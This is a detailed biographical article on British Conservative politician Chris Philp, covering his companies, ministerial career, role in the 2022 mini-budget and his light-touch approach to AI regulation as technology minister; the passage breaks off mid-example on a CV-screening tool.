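# Chris Philp: from business founder to Conservative minister and shadow Home Secretary

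## Who is Chris Philp, and what did he do before Parliament?

Chris Philp (born 6 July 1976) is a British Conservative politician who has represented Croydon South, a constituency on the southern edge of London, since May 2015. He held seven ministerial posts in less than five years, under three prime ministers. Since November 2024 he has been shadow Home Secretary, the opposition's lead spokesperson on policing, immigration and national security. Before Parliament he worked briefly as a management consultant and then spent about fifteen years starting companies.

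| Dates | Office | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2015 – | MP for Croydon South | Backbencher at first |
| 2017 – 2019 | Aide to Treasury and housing ministers | Parliamentary private secretary (PPS) |
| 10 Sept 2019 – 13 Feb 2020 | Ministry of Justice | Parliamentary under-secretary of state |
| 18 Dec 2019 – 13 Feb 2020 | Minister for London | Junior minister |
| 13 Feb 2020 – 16 Sept 2021 | Home Office and Ministry of Justice | Parliamentary under-secretary of state |
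| 16 Sept 2021 – 7 July 2022 | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Parliamentary under-secretary of state |
| 6 Sept – 14 Oct 2022 | Chief Secretary to the Treasury | Cabinet |
| 14 – 25 Oct 2022 | Paymaster General and Minister for the Cabinet Office | Cabinet |
| 26 Oct 2022 – 5 July 2024 | Crime, policing and fire, Home Office | Minister of state |
| 8 July – 5 Nov 2024 | Shadow Leader of the House of Commons | Opposition |
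| 5 Nov 2024 – | Shadow Home Secretary | Opposition |

The dates of Philp's government posts come from his official biography, *The Rt Hon Chris Philp MP*, and from *Chris Philp*, his profile on TheyWorkForYou, a site that tracks MPs. The two sources differ by a day on when he started at DCMS. They also differ on whether he kept the justice job while he was Minister for London.

A secretary of state runs a UK government department and sits in the Cabinet, the group of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs. Each secretary of state has one or more ministers of state, who usually oversee a large area such as policing, and below them parliamentary under-secretaries, the most junior ministers. A parliamentary private secretary (PPS) is an MP who assists a minister without pay, often as a first step towards becoming a minister. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury is second to the Chancellor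 of the Exchequer, the finance minister, but usually sits in the Cabinet because the job involves negotiating every other department's budget.

Shadow ministers have none of these powers, so a shadow Home Secretary does not direct officials or police. The largest opposition party appoints a shadow minister for each senior minister. The shadow follows that minister's work, questions them in the Commons, responds to government bills and works out what the party would do instead.

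### Blueheath

Philp studied physics at University College, Oxford, where he edited the student newspaper *Cherwell*, and graduated in 1997. He then joined the consultancy McKinsey. In 2000 he and a McKinsey colleague, Douglas Gurr, set up Blueheath, an online grocery wholesaler.

Small independent shops at the time mostly bought their stock at a cash and carry, a warehouse where shopkeepers collect goods themselves. Supermarket chains had central buying and their own distribution. Blueheath's founders wanted to sell a similar system to corner shops. Philp told Bedington in *Wholesale revolution*, an early article in the trade magazine The Grocer, that they had "scaled it down for the little guys".

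Blueheath gave each shopkeeper a free computer for ordering online. It pooled the shops' orders and bought in bulk from manufacturers. The goods went to a central distribution centre, where staff sorted them into each shop's order. Local partners then made the deliveries. These were typically fresh-food suppliers whose vans were busy only in the morning, so Blueheath did not have to buy its own fleet. Bedington reported only a small delivery charge on orders below £500, and shops could order as little as they liked and keep their other suppliers.

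Blueheath used software to try to forecast what its shops would order, so that goods arrived shortly before they were needed. Wholesalers that promise next-day delivery normally keep a warehouse full of stock, which ties up money. Philp later told the trade paper Commercial Motor that Blueheath's approach cut stockholding to two days, and that the British Bakeries fleet made the deliveries nationwide (Salter, 2005, *The new recruits*).

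The system had so little in reserve that it could not absorb other people's mistakes. Blueheath's chairman, the former Safeway chief executive Colin Smith, complained to The Grocer about suppliers who delivered on Thursday instead of Wednesday, and about one lorry that went to the head office instead of the depot. But eighteen months after the launch, the company had signed more than 1,200 shopkeepers and had 800 waiting.

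#### How well did it do?

Blueheath is usually described as a success. According to *Christopher Philp*, a copy of his Conservative candidate biography, Philp drove the delivery van himself at the start, and four years later floated a business that had created over 250 jobs. The Startups Team (2021) credits him with building "a £70m AIM-listed business" in *Chris Philp*, a profile that dates from about 2005 despite its later web date. AIM is the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies.

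The flotation did happen, and it went better than planned. Gurr had told The Grocer that he hoped for as much as £15m, and that a listing would make larger customers take a young company seriously. In July 2004 Blueheath raised £18.5m. The £70m, though, looks like a year's sales and not what the company was worth. The Irish Examiner's *Tesco supplier to float stock* put the expected value at about £55m. (Salter's article has £100m, which is hard to reconcile with that.)

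| Financial year | Sales | Loss before tax |
|---|---|---|
| To February 2004 | £62.7m | £7.5m |
| To February 2005 | £70.2m | £6.2m |
| To March 2006 | £132.3m | £4.8m–£5.3m |

The first two rows are from Just Food, a trade news site, and the third is from Igharo and Hunt, who examined the company for The Grocer in 2006. Reports differ slightly on the losses. Igharo and Hunt give £5.7m for the middle year, and their two figures for the last year seem to differ because they treat one-off costs differently.

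Blueheath's losses fell from about 12p for every pound of sales to about 4p, but sales grew only 12% in the year of the flotation, and the near-doubling that followed came mostly from buying two conventional wholesalers, CTM and AC Ward. Igharo and Hunt estimated growth without the acquisitions at 8%, and reported that the auditors might qualify the accounts over whether Blueheath could continue as a going concern, meaning whether it could keep paying its bills. The company was closing its Tamworth depot and selling £5m of new shares at a heavy discount, and Gurr was leaving.

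A rival said Blueheath's prices were too low for its costs. Tim Knowles, a supply-chain specialist, gave Igharo and Hunt a similar explanation. He said grocery margins are so thin that delivering at cash-and-carry prices is profitable only at very large volumes, which Blueheath did not have.

In 2007 Blueheath gained the volume it needed by agreeing to buy Booker, the country's second-largest wholesaler, which had sales of over £3bn. The deal was a reverse takeover, in which a listed company formally buys a larger private one whose owners end up in control. Blueheath issued 1.34 billion new shares to pay for Booker, and The Grocer reported that the Booker side would hold 90% of the combined group, which took the Booker name.

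This was a decent exit for Blueheath's shareholders, whose shares almost doubled on the news before settling at around 25p. Even so, the implied value of their remaining 10% was about £37m, less than the whole company was valued at when it floated. A director of a rival firm told The Grocer that Blueheath had never made a profit. Another industry figure pointed out that it had dropped the stockless depots and the bread lorries, and had needed a sales force and telephone ordering after all. Mark Aylwin, Gurr's successor, maintained that the website had been ahead of its time and would work better with broadband and a larger business behind it.

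Philp helped start a company that grew quickly, employed many people and repeatedly raised investment, but it did not show that its original business model could make money.

Philp's responsibility for this depends on when he left Blueheath, which is unclear. The Startups Team say he founded his next company in 2003. By December 2005 he was its joint managing director and was talking about Blueheath in the past tense. Igharo and Hunt's account of the 2006 crisis does not mention him. It seems safe to say that he had left Blueheath's management by the end of 2005, perhaps well before, and that others were running the company during the going-concern scare, the Booker deal and some of the worst operating figures, such as the Thurrock depot's 65% availability in late 2006.

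Philp was 23 or 24 when he co-founded Blueheath. Igharo and Hunt date the founding to April 2000, when he was 23, while his candidate biography gives his age as 24, which he reached that July. In his first speech as technology minister, *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, Philp (2021) said that he had co-founded the business "when I was 21", which was wrong by about two years. He turned 21 in July 1997, the year he graduated, and later in the speech he placed the work in 2000. He was right that the firm had since become part of Tesco, which bought Booker in 2018, although Blueheath was a very small part of what Tesco was buying.

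### Clearstone

Philp had noticed at Blueheath how hard it was to find lorry drivers. In response, he and Sam Gyimah, another future Conservative MP, founded Clearstone to train people on low incomes or out of work and then place them with haulage firms.

The company advertised in the national press, sold applicants a five-day course for £999 and sent them to approved driving instructors around the country. Lloyds TSB could lend them the fee. Clearstone then tried to find them jobs at large logistics companies such as Exel and TNT. Philp told Salter that the adverts drew about 3,000 enquiries a month and that 15% of enquirers signed up. That would be about 5,400 trainees a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,000 or so that the Startups Team reported for 2005, on turnover of £5m.

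Some in the haulage trade accused Clearstone of being a sales and marketing operation with little interest in whether its recruits could do the job. Salter could not test this claim, but most of the clients Salter spoke to were satisfied with their drivers.

Mace Magazine's *Chris Philp* reports that Philp won an Emerging Entrepreneur of the Year award for London from Ernst & Young and The Times in 2003, and one from the CBI, the employers' organisation, in 2005.

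Clearstone failed twice. Paul Jacobs had joined as an outside chief executive in October 2006, according to Recruiter's *Private equity firm buys Clearstone* (the web page is dated 2012, five years after the sale). The company went into administration, the UK procedure in which an insolvency specialist takes over a firm that cannot pay its debts, and the private equity firm RCapital bought it in the summer of 2007. The announcement of the sale, dated 8 June and preserved in a drivers' forum thread, *clearstone*, mentioned "ambitious expansion plans" but not the administration.

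RCapital put in more than £1.25m, and the losses shrank but did not stop. In January 2008 the directors concluded that they needed at least another £3m and could not raise it. Recruiter's *Clearstone losses drive it back into administration* reports that the training division then stopped trading and made all its staff redundant, and that customers who had paid over £1,000 for courses were offered a helpline.

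Philp seems to have had little connection with the second collapse. Companies House's *Clearstone West Herts Training Limited*, the official record of a related company, shows that he and Gyimah resigned as directors on 3 August 2007, two months after the sale. The record does not cover the main Clearstone company, so he may have kept some connection, but nothing suggests that he was still running the business when it closed. He was more closely connected with the first failure, as a co-founder who was still a director of at least one Clearstone company at the time, even if Jacobs had been chief executive for some months.

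He also set up a charity, the Next Big Thing, to interest inner-city teenagers in starting businesses. According to the Startups Team, it closed after failing to raise enough money to continue.

### Pluto, and the interests he kept

Philp founded Pluto Finance to lend to property developers. It offers short-term bridging loans, construction finance and loans on blocks built for rent. He has been a member of its parent, Pluto Partners, since 2011.

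When Philp became Chief Secretary to the Treasury in September 2022, he held more than 15% of Pluto Partners, and his new job covered housing, planning and infrastructure spending. The trade site Mortgage Solutions asked about the stake. A spokesperson for the lender said that he "no longer has any involvement in the running of the business", but did not say when his involvement had ended. Philp told Downes of the local news site Inside Croydon that he was going through "the regular Treasury process to declare and manage interests" and had no part in the day-to-day running of Pluto. He added that he held everything in his own name, with no trusts, and paid full UK tax on it.

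That addresses whether he was choosing which developers got loans, but not really the conflict of interest, which comes from owning the stake. Someone with a large share of a property lender stands to gain from policies that help developers, whether or not he works there. The rules did not forbid this. Mortgage Solutions understood that he had declared the holdings as required, and the Ministerial Code left him and his department to manage any conflict. He was out of the Treasury after 38 days, so there was little time for the question to matter.

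One detail of the coverage was slightly unfair to Philp. Mortgage Solutions wrote that a Pluto subsidiary was accredited in March 2021 for the government's pandemic loan scheme for businesses. According to his entry in the register of MPs' interests, in TheyWorkForYou's *Chris Philp* (2026), the link was more distant, as the accredited lender was a company that bought services from a Pluto subsidiary.

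He has kept the main holdings. As of April 2026 he declared stakes of more than 15% in three Pluto partnerships and in Millgap, a consulting and investment company, along with shares worth over £70,000 in Galenic Laboratories, a pharmacy business. Two other Pluto partnerships he declared in 2022 were no longer listed. The register gives only these thresholds, so the exact value of his stakes and his income from them can't be determined from it.

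### Early politics

Philp began his political career while still running Clearstone. He chaired the Bow Group, a Conservative think tank, in 2004–05, and contributed to its book *Conservative Revival*, for which David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, wrote the foreword. In May 2006 he won a seat on the council of Camden, the north London borough where Clearstone had its offices. He beat the council's Labour leader in Gospel Oak, a ward that had not elected a Conservative for over twenty years. He served one term.

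In 2010 he stood for Parliament in Hampstead and Kilburn against the sitting Labour MP and former film star Glenda Jackson. He took 32.7% of the vote and lost by 42 votes, the closest result in England at that election.

In September 2013, the TaxPayers' Alliance, a campaign group for lower taxes, published Philp's paper *Work for the Dole*. He proposed requiring people who claimed unemployment benefit, known in Britain as "the dole", to do community work and training in return, and stopping payments to those who refused.

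Two months later the Conservatives in Croydon South, a far safer seat than Hampstead, chose him as their candidate. UK Parliament's *Chris Philp Elections won* records that he won the seat on 7 May 2015 with 54.5% of the vote and a majority of 17,140.

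## How did he rise to the Cabinet, and why did he lose the Treasury post?

Philp went from new backbencher to attending Cabinet in seven years, helped by a safe seat. His route was fairly ordinary. He sat on a select committee, spent two years as an unpaid aide, and then held a series of junior ministerial jobs.

| General election | Philp's majority in Croydon South | Conservatives nationally |
|---|---|---|
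| 2015 | 17,140 | Won a small majority |
| 2017 | 11,406 | Lost their majority but stayed in office |
| 2019 | 12,339 | Won a majority of 80 |
| 2024 | 2,313 | Lost to Labour |

In 2017 his share of the vote fell from 54.5% to 54.4%, but his majority shrank mainly because voters who had backed smaller parties switched to Labour. By 2024 the seat was no longer safe, and he held it by 4.7 percentage points.

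### Backbench campaigns

In July 2015 fellow MPs elected Philp to the Treasury Committee, the cross-party group that questions the Chancellor and the Bank of England. He was the first Conservative of the 2015 intake to win a place on it, and he stayed until May 2017, according to TheyWorkForYou.

He opposed Brexit before the 2016 referendum. This did not obviously harm his career, and Liz Truss, who later promoted him to the Cabinet, had also campaigned to remain.

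His other causes were mostly local. English law bans new grammar schools, which select pupils by exam, so in October 2015 he argued that an existing one should open an annexe in Croydon.

Southern Rail took up more of his time. A long dispute between the company and the RMT union was disrupting its trains, which serve his constituency. In January 2017 Philp called on the government to take control of the franchise, an unusual request from a free-market Conservative. He also proposed a private member's bill (one introduced by a backbencher) to ban "unreasonable" and "damaging" strikes on essential services. More than 120 Conservative MPs backed calls for tougher strike laws that month, but his bill did not become law. Relations with the unions stayed poor. Cronxite (2022), the political editor of Inside Croydon, recalled a union leader repeatedly calling Philp a liar on live television.

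### Courts and immigration

After the 2017 election Philp became a parliamentary private secretary (PPS) at the Treasury, and in January 2018 he moved to assist Sajid Javid, then the housing secretary. He was the Conservative Party's vice-chairman for policy from December 2018 to May 2019. He backed Javid for the party leadership that summer. Boris Johnson won and made Javid Chancellor, and Philp followed Javid to the Treasury as his PPS. About a month later, Johnson gave Philp his first ministerial job.

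That job, which he started on 10 September 2019, was at the Ministry of Justice, which runs the courts, prisons and probation service in England and Wales. In February 2020 Johnson added a Home Office role, and Philp became minister for immigration compliance and courts. Immigration compliance means enforcing the rules on who may enter and stay, including by removing people who have no right to remain. Combining the two briefs made some sense, because people facing removal often appeal to tribunals that the Ministry of Justice runs.

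Both briefs were difficult at the time. Weeks after Philp took the joint post, the pandemic halted jury trials and the Crown Court backlog grew. Small-boat crossings of the Channel also rose steeply while he was at the Home Office.

Much of his work was on legislation. In May and June 2021 he sat on the committee that examined the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill, which lengthened sentences for some serious crimes and gave police more power to restrict protests. His next large bill was the Nationality and Borders Bill, the government's main legislative response to the Channel crossings. TheyWorkForYou lists him on its committee for only four days, because Johnson moved him to DCMS the day after he joined the committee, and his successor, Tom Pursglove, took over. Both bills were government policy under Priti Patel, the Home Secretary, and a junior minister's job was mainly to defend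 and amend them.

### Leaving Johnson, backing Truss

Philp was technology minister for ten months. He resigned on 7 July 2022 in protest at Johnson's leadership, about a day and a half after Javid and Rishi Sunak had started a wave of resignations. Dozens of others had already resigned by then, so doing the same was not very risky. Johnson announced his own departure the same day.

Philp supported Truss in the contest that followed. She became prime minister on 6 September and made him Chief Secretary to the Treasury. According to the list of appointments in UKPOL's *Liz Truss*, he would "attend Cabinet", which means going to its meetings without being a full member.

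The Chief Secretary works on departmental budgets, which cover only the spending side of the public finances. The Chancellor is responsible for tax and settles the large decisions with the prime minister. This division matters for judging Philp because the events that followed were almost entirely about tax.

### The mini-budget

On 23 September, when Philp had been in the job for 17 days, the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced the package that became known as the mini-budget. The government called it the Growth Plan. Its main measures were:

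- abolishing the 45% rate of income tax on earnings above £150,000
- cutting the basic rate of income tax to 19% in April 2023, a year early
- reversing a recent rise in National Insurance, a tax on earnings
- cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax, which would stay at 19%
- cutting stamp duty, the tax on buying a home
- removing the cap on bankers' bonuses.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 19 measures with a permanent cost of over £45bn, and criticised the lack of scrutiny. The government was already paying for an expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. It also published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official fiscal watchdog, as PoliticsHome's *Every Announcement In Kwasi Kwarteng's Not-So-Mini-Budget Explained* noted. Investors therefore had no independent estimate of how much the government would need to borrow.

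The pound rose briefly while Kwarteng was speaking, and Philp posted on Twitter, "Great to see sterling strengthening on the back of the new UK Growth Plan." The pound then fell to its lowest level against the dollar since 1985, and the following Monday it fell to its lowest ever.

| Date in 2022 | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | 1.35 |
| Thursday 22 September | 1.13 |
| Friday 23 September, low point | 1.0896 |
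| Monday 26 September, low point | 1.03 |

Friday's low is from HuffPost UK, and the other rates are from Rothschild & Co's *Strategy blog* (2022).

Philp later deleted the post, saying that it had been "an interesting move which I responded to". He had mistakenly judged the policy by a few minutes of trading. By the next day, he was instead telling Sky News that the government was not acting for the sake of "intraday moves in the currency market", as the Cyprus Mail (2022) reported.

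The bond market was a bigger problem than the currency. The government borrows by selling bonds called gilts, and their prices fell so sharply that some pension funds were in danger. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying gilts to steady the market. Lenders withdrew mortgages and brought them back at higher rates. One MP later told the Commons about a constituent whose 4.28% offer disappeared the day after the statement, leaving her with a two-year deal at 6.9%.

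Philp gave a round of interviews on 29 September. In LBC's *Furious Nick Ferrari blasts treasury minister's 'pitiful' explanation* (2022), he attributed the market moves of the preceding months largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. City AM's *Chief sec to the Treasury* reports that he also said he was "not going to apologise" for a plan to grow the economy. In the same interview, he accepted that abolishing the 45% rate would help the better off, and argued that Britain needed to attract them because they could choose where to live.

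Three days later, at the Conservative Party conference, he rejected the claim that the package disproportionately benefited high earners. That was hard to reconcile with what he had just conceded, or with the distribution of the tax cuts. The Resolution Foundation's *Blowing the budget* (2022) calculated that, counting all the personal tax changes announced in that Parliament, only people earning over £155,000 would get a net tax cut.

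At the conference Philp gave the mini-budget "9.5 out of 10". Gerard Lyons, an economist who had advised Truss, gave it 8 and thought the top-rate cut should have waited for a full, costed budget. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Conservative Conference 2022 (part 1)* (2022) records Philp telling a meeting that Sunday afternoon that the government would "stick by its plans". At seven that evening the chairman of the Conservative backbenchers warned Truss that she did not have the votes to abolish the 45% rate. She and Kwarteng had dropped the plan by the morning.

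#### His defence in the Commons

On 12 October Kwarteng was in Washington for International Monetary Fund meetings, so Philp had to answer an urgent question on the economy. He argued that the pressures were global, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Since January the Bank of England's base rate had risen from 0.25% to 2.25%, and the American equivalent from 0.25% to 3.25%. Two-year government bonds yielded about the same in both countries. The pound had fallen about 15% against the dollar over the year, and so had the euro.

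This was partly true, as mortgage rates had been rising well before September. But a year-long trend does not explain a collapse that began on a single Friday. Philp's bond figures were also less reassuring than he suggested. If the British base rate was a full point lower and two-year yields were the same, investors presumably expected British rates to rise further. The worst trouble was in any case in long-dated gilts, which pension funds hold, not two-year ones. When Rachel Reeves, the shadow Chancellor, asked why no other central bank had needed to step in three times in less than three weeks, Philp did not address the question in his reply.

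Mel Stride, the Conservative chair of Philp's old Treasury Committee, asked whether the government might retreat further on tax. Philp said there were "no plans to reverse any of the tax measures". He also promised no real-terms spending cuts and said that debt would fall as a share of the economy in the medium term. Another MP put the gap in the public finances at £60bn. Philp could keep all three promises only if growth was much stronger. The OBR's forecasts were not due until 31 October.

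Then a friendly backbencher asked whether low unemployment and a good growth forecast resulted directly from government policy. Philp, who would leave the Treasury two days later, agreed and praised the "sagacity" of the government's economic policies.

### Whose decisions were they?

Truss told the BBC that abolishing the 45% rate had been the Chancellor's decision. According to Cronxite, her aides then told journalists that it was all Philp's idea. He was widely reported to have presented a paper proposing the cut, and The London Economic dates the paper to the leadership campaign, before Truss made him Chief Secretary.

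Asked about this on Sky News, Philp replied, "I wouldn't describe it as my idea", and said that the Chancellor and prime minister ultimately make the decisions. O'Grady (2022), in *Who is to blame for the 45p tax cut fiasco?*, thought Philp had probably suggested something like it, but said the idea could also have come from Kwarteng himself or Andrew Griffith, another Treasury minister. Kwarteng eventually said that he owned the policy.

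Philp probably did argue for the top-rate cut, given the reports and how carefully he avoided denying that there was a paper. But nothing in the public record shows that he decided on any of the tax measures or chose to publish them without a forecast. Barber's *Architect of disastrous Truss mini-budget slammed* quotes a Labour spokesperson who later called him "the architect of the Liz Truss Budget", which overstates his role.

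His own account changed after Truss fell. HuffPost UK's *Nick Ferrari Cuts Off Minister After He Refuses To Apologise* (2022) reports that he said three times in an interview on 4 November that he "wasn't the decision maker". He called the growth strategy well founded, but said he had thought the package should be "balanced", with measures on spending as well as tax and a fiscal framework. He would not say whether Truss and Kwarteng had overruled him. The Liberal Democrats accused him of "huge arrogance" for not apologising. Years later, as shadow Home Secretary, he went further in the BBC's *Britons need better work ethic, says senior Tory MP*, saying he had urged restraint at the time and nobody had listened.

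His account may well be true. Ministers have to defend agreed policy in public whatever they said in private, so his interviews and Commons answers don't disprove it. But the only evidence for it is his own word, and he could have been loyal without rating the package 9.5 out of 10. The spending plans he says were missing were also his department's responsibility, and specifically his. He had been there less than three weeks, which is a reasonable excuse for not having the plans ready but a weaker one for defending a package that lacked them.

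### Eleven days at the Cabinet Office

Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October and moved Philp out of the Treasury the same day, after he had been in post for 38 days. She made Jeremy Hunt Chancellor and Edward Argar Chief Secretary. Philp's removal looks like part of a clear-out rather than a response to any one thing he had done. Truss was abandoning her tax policy two days after Philp had told the Commons there were no plans to do so. On the afternoon of 14 October she announced that corporation tax would rise, and on 17 October Hunt scrapped most of the remaining tax cuts.

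Philp swapped jobs with Argar, becoming Paymaster General and Minister for the Cabinet Office. He had also succeeded Argar at the Ministry of Justice in 2019. The Paymaster General is formally responsible for making payments on behalf of departments, including salaries and compensation, according to City AM's *Edward Argar replaces Chris Philp as new treasury minister*. The Cabinet Office role was closer to Philp's earlier work, since it put him in charge of the government's digital operations, according to Tech Monitor (2022).

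He had little time to do anything with either. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, and Sunak replaced her five days later. Sunak, whom Philp had opposed in the summer, kept him in government but removed him from the Cabinet, returning him to the Home Office as policing minister.

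## What did he say and do about AI as technology minister?

Philp had been technology minister for less than a week when he launched the UK's first National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021, so he can't have had much to do with writing it. The Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and the business department, had led the drafting. The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, had called for a strategy in January. Officials had since spoken to hundreds of organisations and individuals, as Philp acknowledged at the launch.

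His own contribution came over the following ten months, when he argued in speeches and in Parliament for regulating AI lightly.

### The National AI Strategy

The Strategy is a ten-year plan with three aims, or "pillars":

- investing in what AI development needs over the long term, such as skilled people, data, computing power and finance
- helping every sector and region to benefit from AI
- governing AI in a way that encourages innovation and protects the public.

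Many of the individual commitments were to pilots, reviews and further documents. The government had not decided how to regulate AI. Since 2018 it had held that existing regulators could best deal with AI in their own sectors. DCMS's *National AI Strategy* (2021) gives several reasons for this: it is hard to say which part of a system is the AI, the risks depend on what people use it for, and a regulator can respond to a particular harm faster than the government can agree on rules for the whole economy. But the department also saw problems, including contradictory requirements in different sectors and issues that might not be covered by any regulator. It planned to consider removing some rules, keeping the existing system, or adding cross-sector principles or rules for AI. It would announce its choice in early 2022 in a white paper, a document of firm policy proposals.

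Philp sounded more decided than this in his launch speech. He said the government would keep intervention to a minimum, generally use existing structures and approach the subject with a "permissive mindset", but would still avoid harm to the public "where there is evidence it exists".

Waiting for evidence works well when harm appears early and on a small scale, and someone can put it right. It works less well when the victims can't see what happened to them, and it is a poor way to deal with a rare disaster, because the first good evidence may be the disaster itself.

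#### AGI and catastrophic risk

The Strategy does cover risks of that kind. In it, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and it is non-aligned if its goals conflict with human ones. The government promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work on assessing long-term safety, and that within about six months the government would have people monitoring developments relevant to AI safety. It also promised to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. This was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few governments were writing about AGI.

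Philp did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk in his launch speech or in his two speeches on technology in March 2022. His written answers to MPs include *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on sharing productivity gains with workers, and *Arts* (2022), on jobs for performers. A web search found no parliamentary answer by him on either AGI or catastrophic risk, although a full search of Hansard, the official record of debates, might find one. A minister would also not naturally raise the subject at a technology conference. Still, there is no sign that it was one of his priorities, even though it was in the document he had launched.

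### The argument from genetically modified crops

On 9 March 2022, Philp explained in a speech in Manchester why he wanted light regulation (*Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy speech at Digital City Festival*). He said the EU had over-regulated genetically modified organisms, so innovation mainly took place in the United States. He thought Europe now risked doing the same with data. Because Britain had left the EU, he argued, it could avoid this mistake with both data and AI.

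He was partly right about the crops. American farmers adopted GM varieties on a very large scale from the mid-1990s, while the EU approved hardly any for growing, and companies had little reason to develop seeds that European farmers could not plant. But British supermarkets also removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food in the late 1990s because shoppers did not want them, and looser approval rules would not have persuaded those shoppers. If public distrust did much to hold GM crops back, the lesson for AI might be that a new technology needs rules people trust.

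American seed companies also had a much larger home market than British AI companies have. An ambitious British AI company will probably want customers in the EU, and EU rules apply to what it sells there wherever it is based. The law firm Cooley (2022) warned that the benefits of the government's later proposals might be limited because many companies would have to comply with the EU regime anyway. A company that builds one product to the EU standard saves little from lighter rules at home. The savings would be larger for companies that sell only in Britain, and perhaps for those testing an early version before they export it.

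Philp's own figures don't support his argument much either. He told the Manchester audience that British technology companies had raised £29.4bn in 2021, double the German total. But those companies had grown up under EU rules, and in 2021 they were still working under a data protection law inherited from the EU. Something other than regulation must explain most of their lead over Germany. America's lead in AI also predates the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission only proposed in April 2021. Heavy regulation may still be harmful, but it was probably not the main reason Europe was behind.

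In the same speech Philp accepted much of the opposing case. He said well-designed regulation could be "an enabler of innovation, not a blocker", because it made consumers more willing to trust and use digital products. His example was financial technology, where he credited Britain's "enlightened approach" to regulation with helping to create a world-leading industry. This seems a stronger argument than the one about crops because it rests on something British regulators had done, though it supports having good rules and not necessarily having few of them.

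### What the department delivered

| Date | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | AI assurance roadmap | A plan for an industry that checks AI systems, much as auditors check accounts |
| January 2022 | AI Standards Hub pilot | More British influence over global technical standards |
| February 2022 | AI scholarships doubled | More students from underrepresented groups |
| March 2022 | New round of Turing AI fellowships | Up to £20m for leading researchers |
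| June 2022 | Digital Strategy | One document for the government's digital policies |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body, wrote the roadmap. In his speech *International collaboration on AI and data governance* on 23 March 2022, Philp called it the first major step towards reviewing how Britain governs AI, and said assurance could become a multi-billion-pound industry. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led the Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory.

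In his *2022 Comments on AI Technology*, Philp announced the doubling of scholarships for master's conversion courses, to a total of up to 2,000. The courses let graduates in other subjects move into AI.

These measures were sensible but fairly small, and most of them carried out or extended plans already in the Strategy. For comparison, the government had put £2.3bn into AI between 2014 and the launch.

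The Digital Strategy was broader but contained less that was new. Philp told the Commons in his *2022 Statement on the UK's Digital Strategy* that its purpose was to bring "cohesion" to policies that different departments were already pursuing. He said investment in British technology in 2021 was £27.4bn, £2bn less than the figure he had given in Manchester three months earlier.

In November 2021 Philp was still promising a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022. By March 2022 he was saying "later this year". The government published it in March 2023, after he had left the post.

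### Binding duties for online platforms

Philp was far less permissive about social media than about AI. He led for the government in May and June 2022, when a Commons committee went through the Online Safety Bill line by line. The bill required social media companies and search engines to deal with illegal material and protect children, and made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcement. It became law in October 2023.

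He had defended its main features the previous November in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Digital regulation*, 2021). Ofcom would be able to fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue. Senior managers would be personally liable for the information they gave Ofcom, which could have a service cut off in Britain if its owners refused to comply. The government was providing £110m over three years, mostly for Ofcom, which would hire about 300 more staff.

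At the same hearing he promised that the new approach to AI would be "pro-innovation and light-touch". He also criticised the "possibly even oppressive" rules that "Napoleonic code jurisdictions" might favour. When Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative technology minister, asked whether he had a particular country in mind, Philp said he did not.

These positions can be reconciled because Philp wanted evidence of harm before regulating, and by 2021 there was plenty for social media. The worst problems there also involved a fairly small number of large companies, which one regulator could supervise, whereas AI was a set of techniques used everywhere from hospitals to banks.

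Philp told the Lords that some technologies, "possibly including AI", had unexpectedly worsened inequality for particular groups. He also agreed with Baroness Buscombe that AI did not fit existing regulation.

The bill also weakens one of his arguments against a law on AI, that fixed rules would soon be out of date. As he explained to the committee, the bill sets out broad duties, and Ofcom fills in the detail through codes of practice that it can update when circumstances change. The government could have written an AI law the same way, so flexibility can't have been its only reason for keeping AI principles out of legislation. The decision also reflected a view about how much to require of companies.

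Philp was also confident that Britain could regulate foreign companies on its own. He said Britain was the second-largest market for most of the big online firms, after the United States, and that if it required changes, the firms might find it easiest to make them worldwide.

### The July 2022 policy paper

On 18 July 2022, eleven days after Philp resigned, the government published its first full account of how it would regulate AI, with forewords by Nadine Dorries, the Culture Secretary, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the Business Secretary. The press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, quotes Philp's successor, Damian Collins. But officials must have done most of the work while Philp was the minister, and the policy closely matches what he had been saying since September 2021. He seems to deserve a good share of the credit or blame, along with Dorries and Kwarteng.

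In DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the government declined to give a single definition of AI. It described two characteristics instead. AI systems are "adaptive", because they learn patterns from data, which makes their results hard to explain. They are also "autonomous", because they can act without a person choosing each step, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Regulators would interpret six principles for their own sectors:

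- AI should be safe.
- It should be secure and work as its designers intended.
- It should be suitably transparent and explainable.
- It should be fair.
- An identifiable person or company should be legally responsible for it.
- People should have a way to challenge its results.

The principles would not be law, at least at first. The government wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter, and to focus on "real, identifiable" risks rather than hypothetical ones. It said in its press release that regulators "must apply" the principles, but wrote more cautiously in the paper that they would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". The department did not rule out legislating later, and conceded that some regulators lacked the powers or expertise they would need.

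#### A CV-screening tool in Britain and the EU

Suppose a British company sells software that ranks job applicants and has trained it on an employer's past hiring decisions. If the employer used to prefer men, the software may have learnt to rank women lower.

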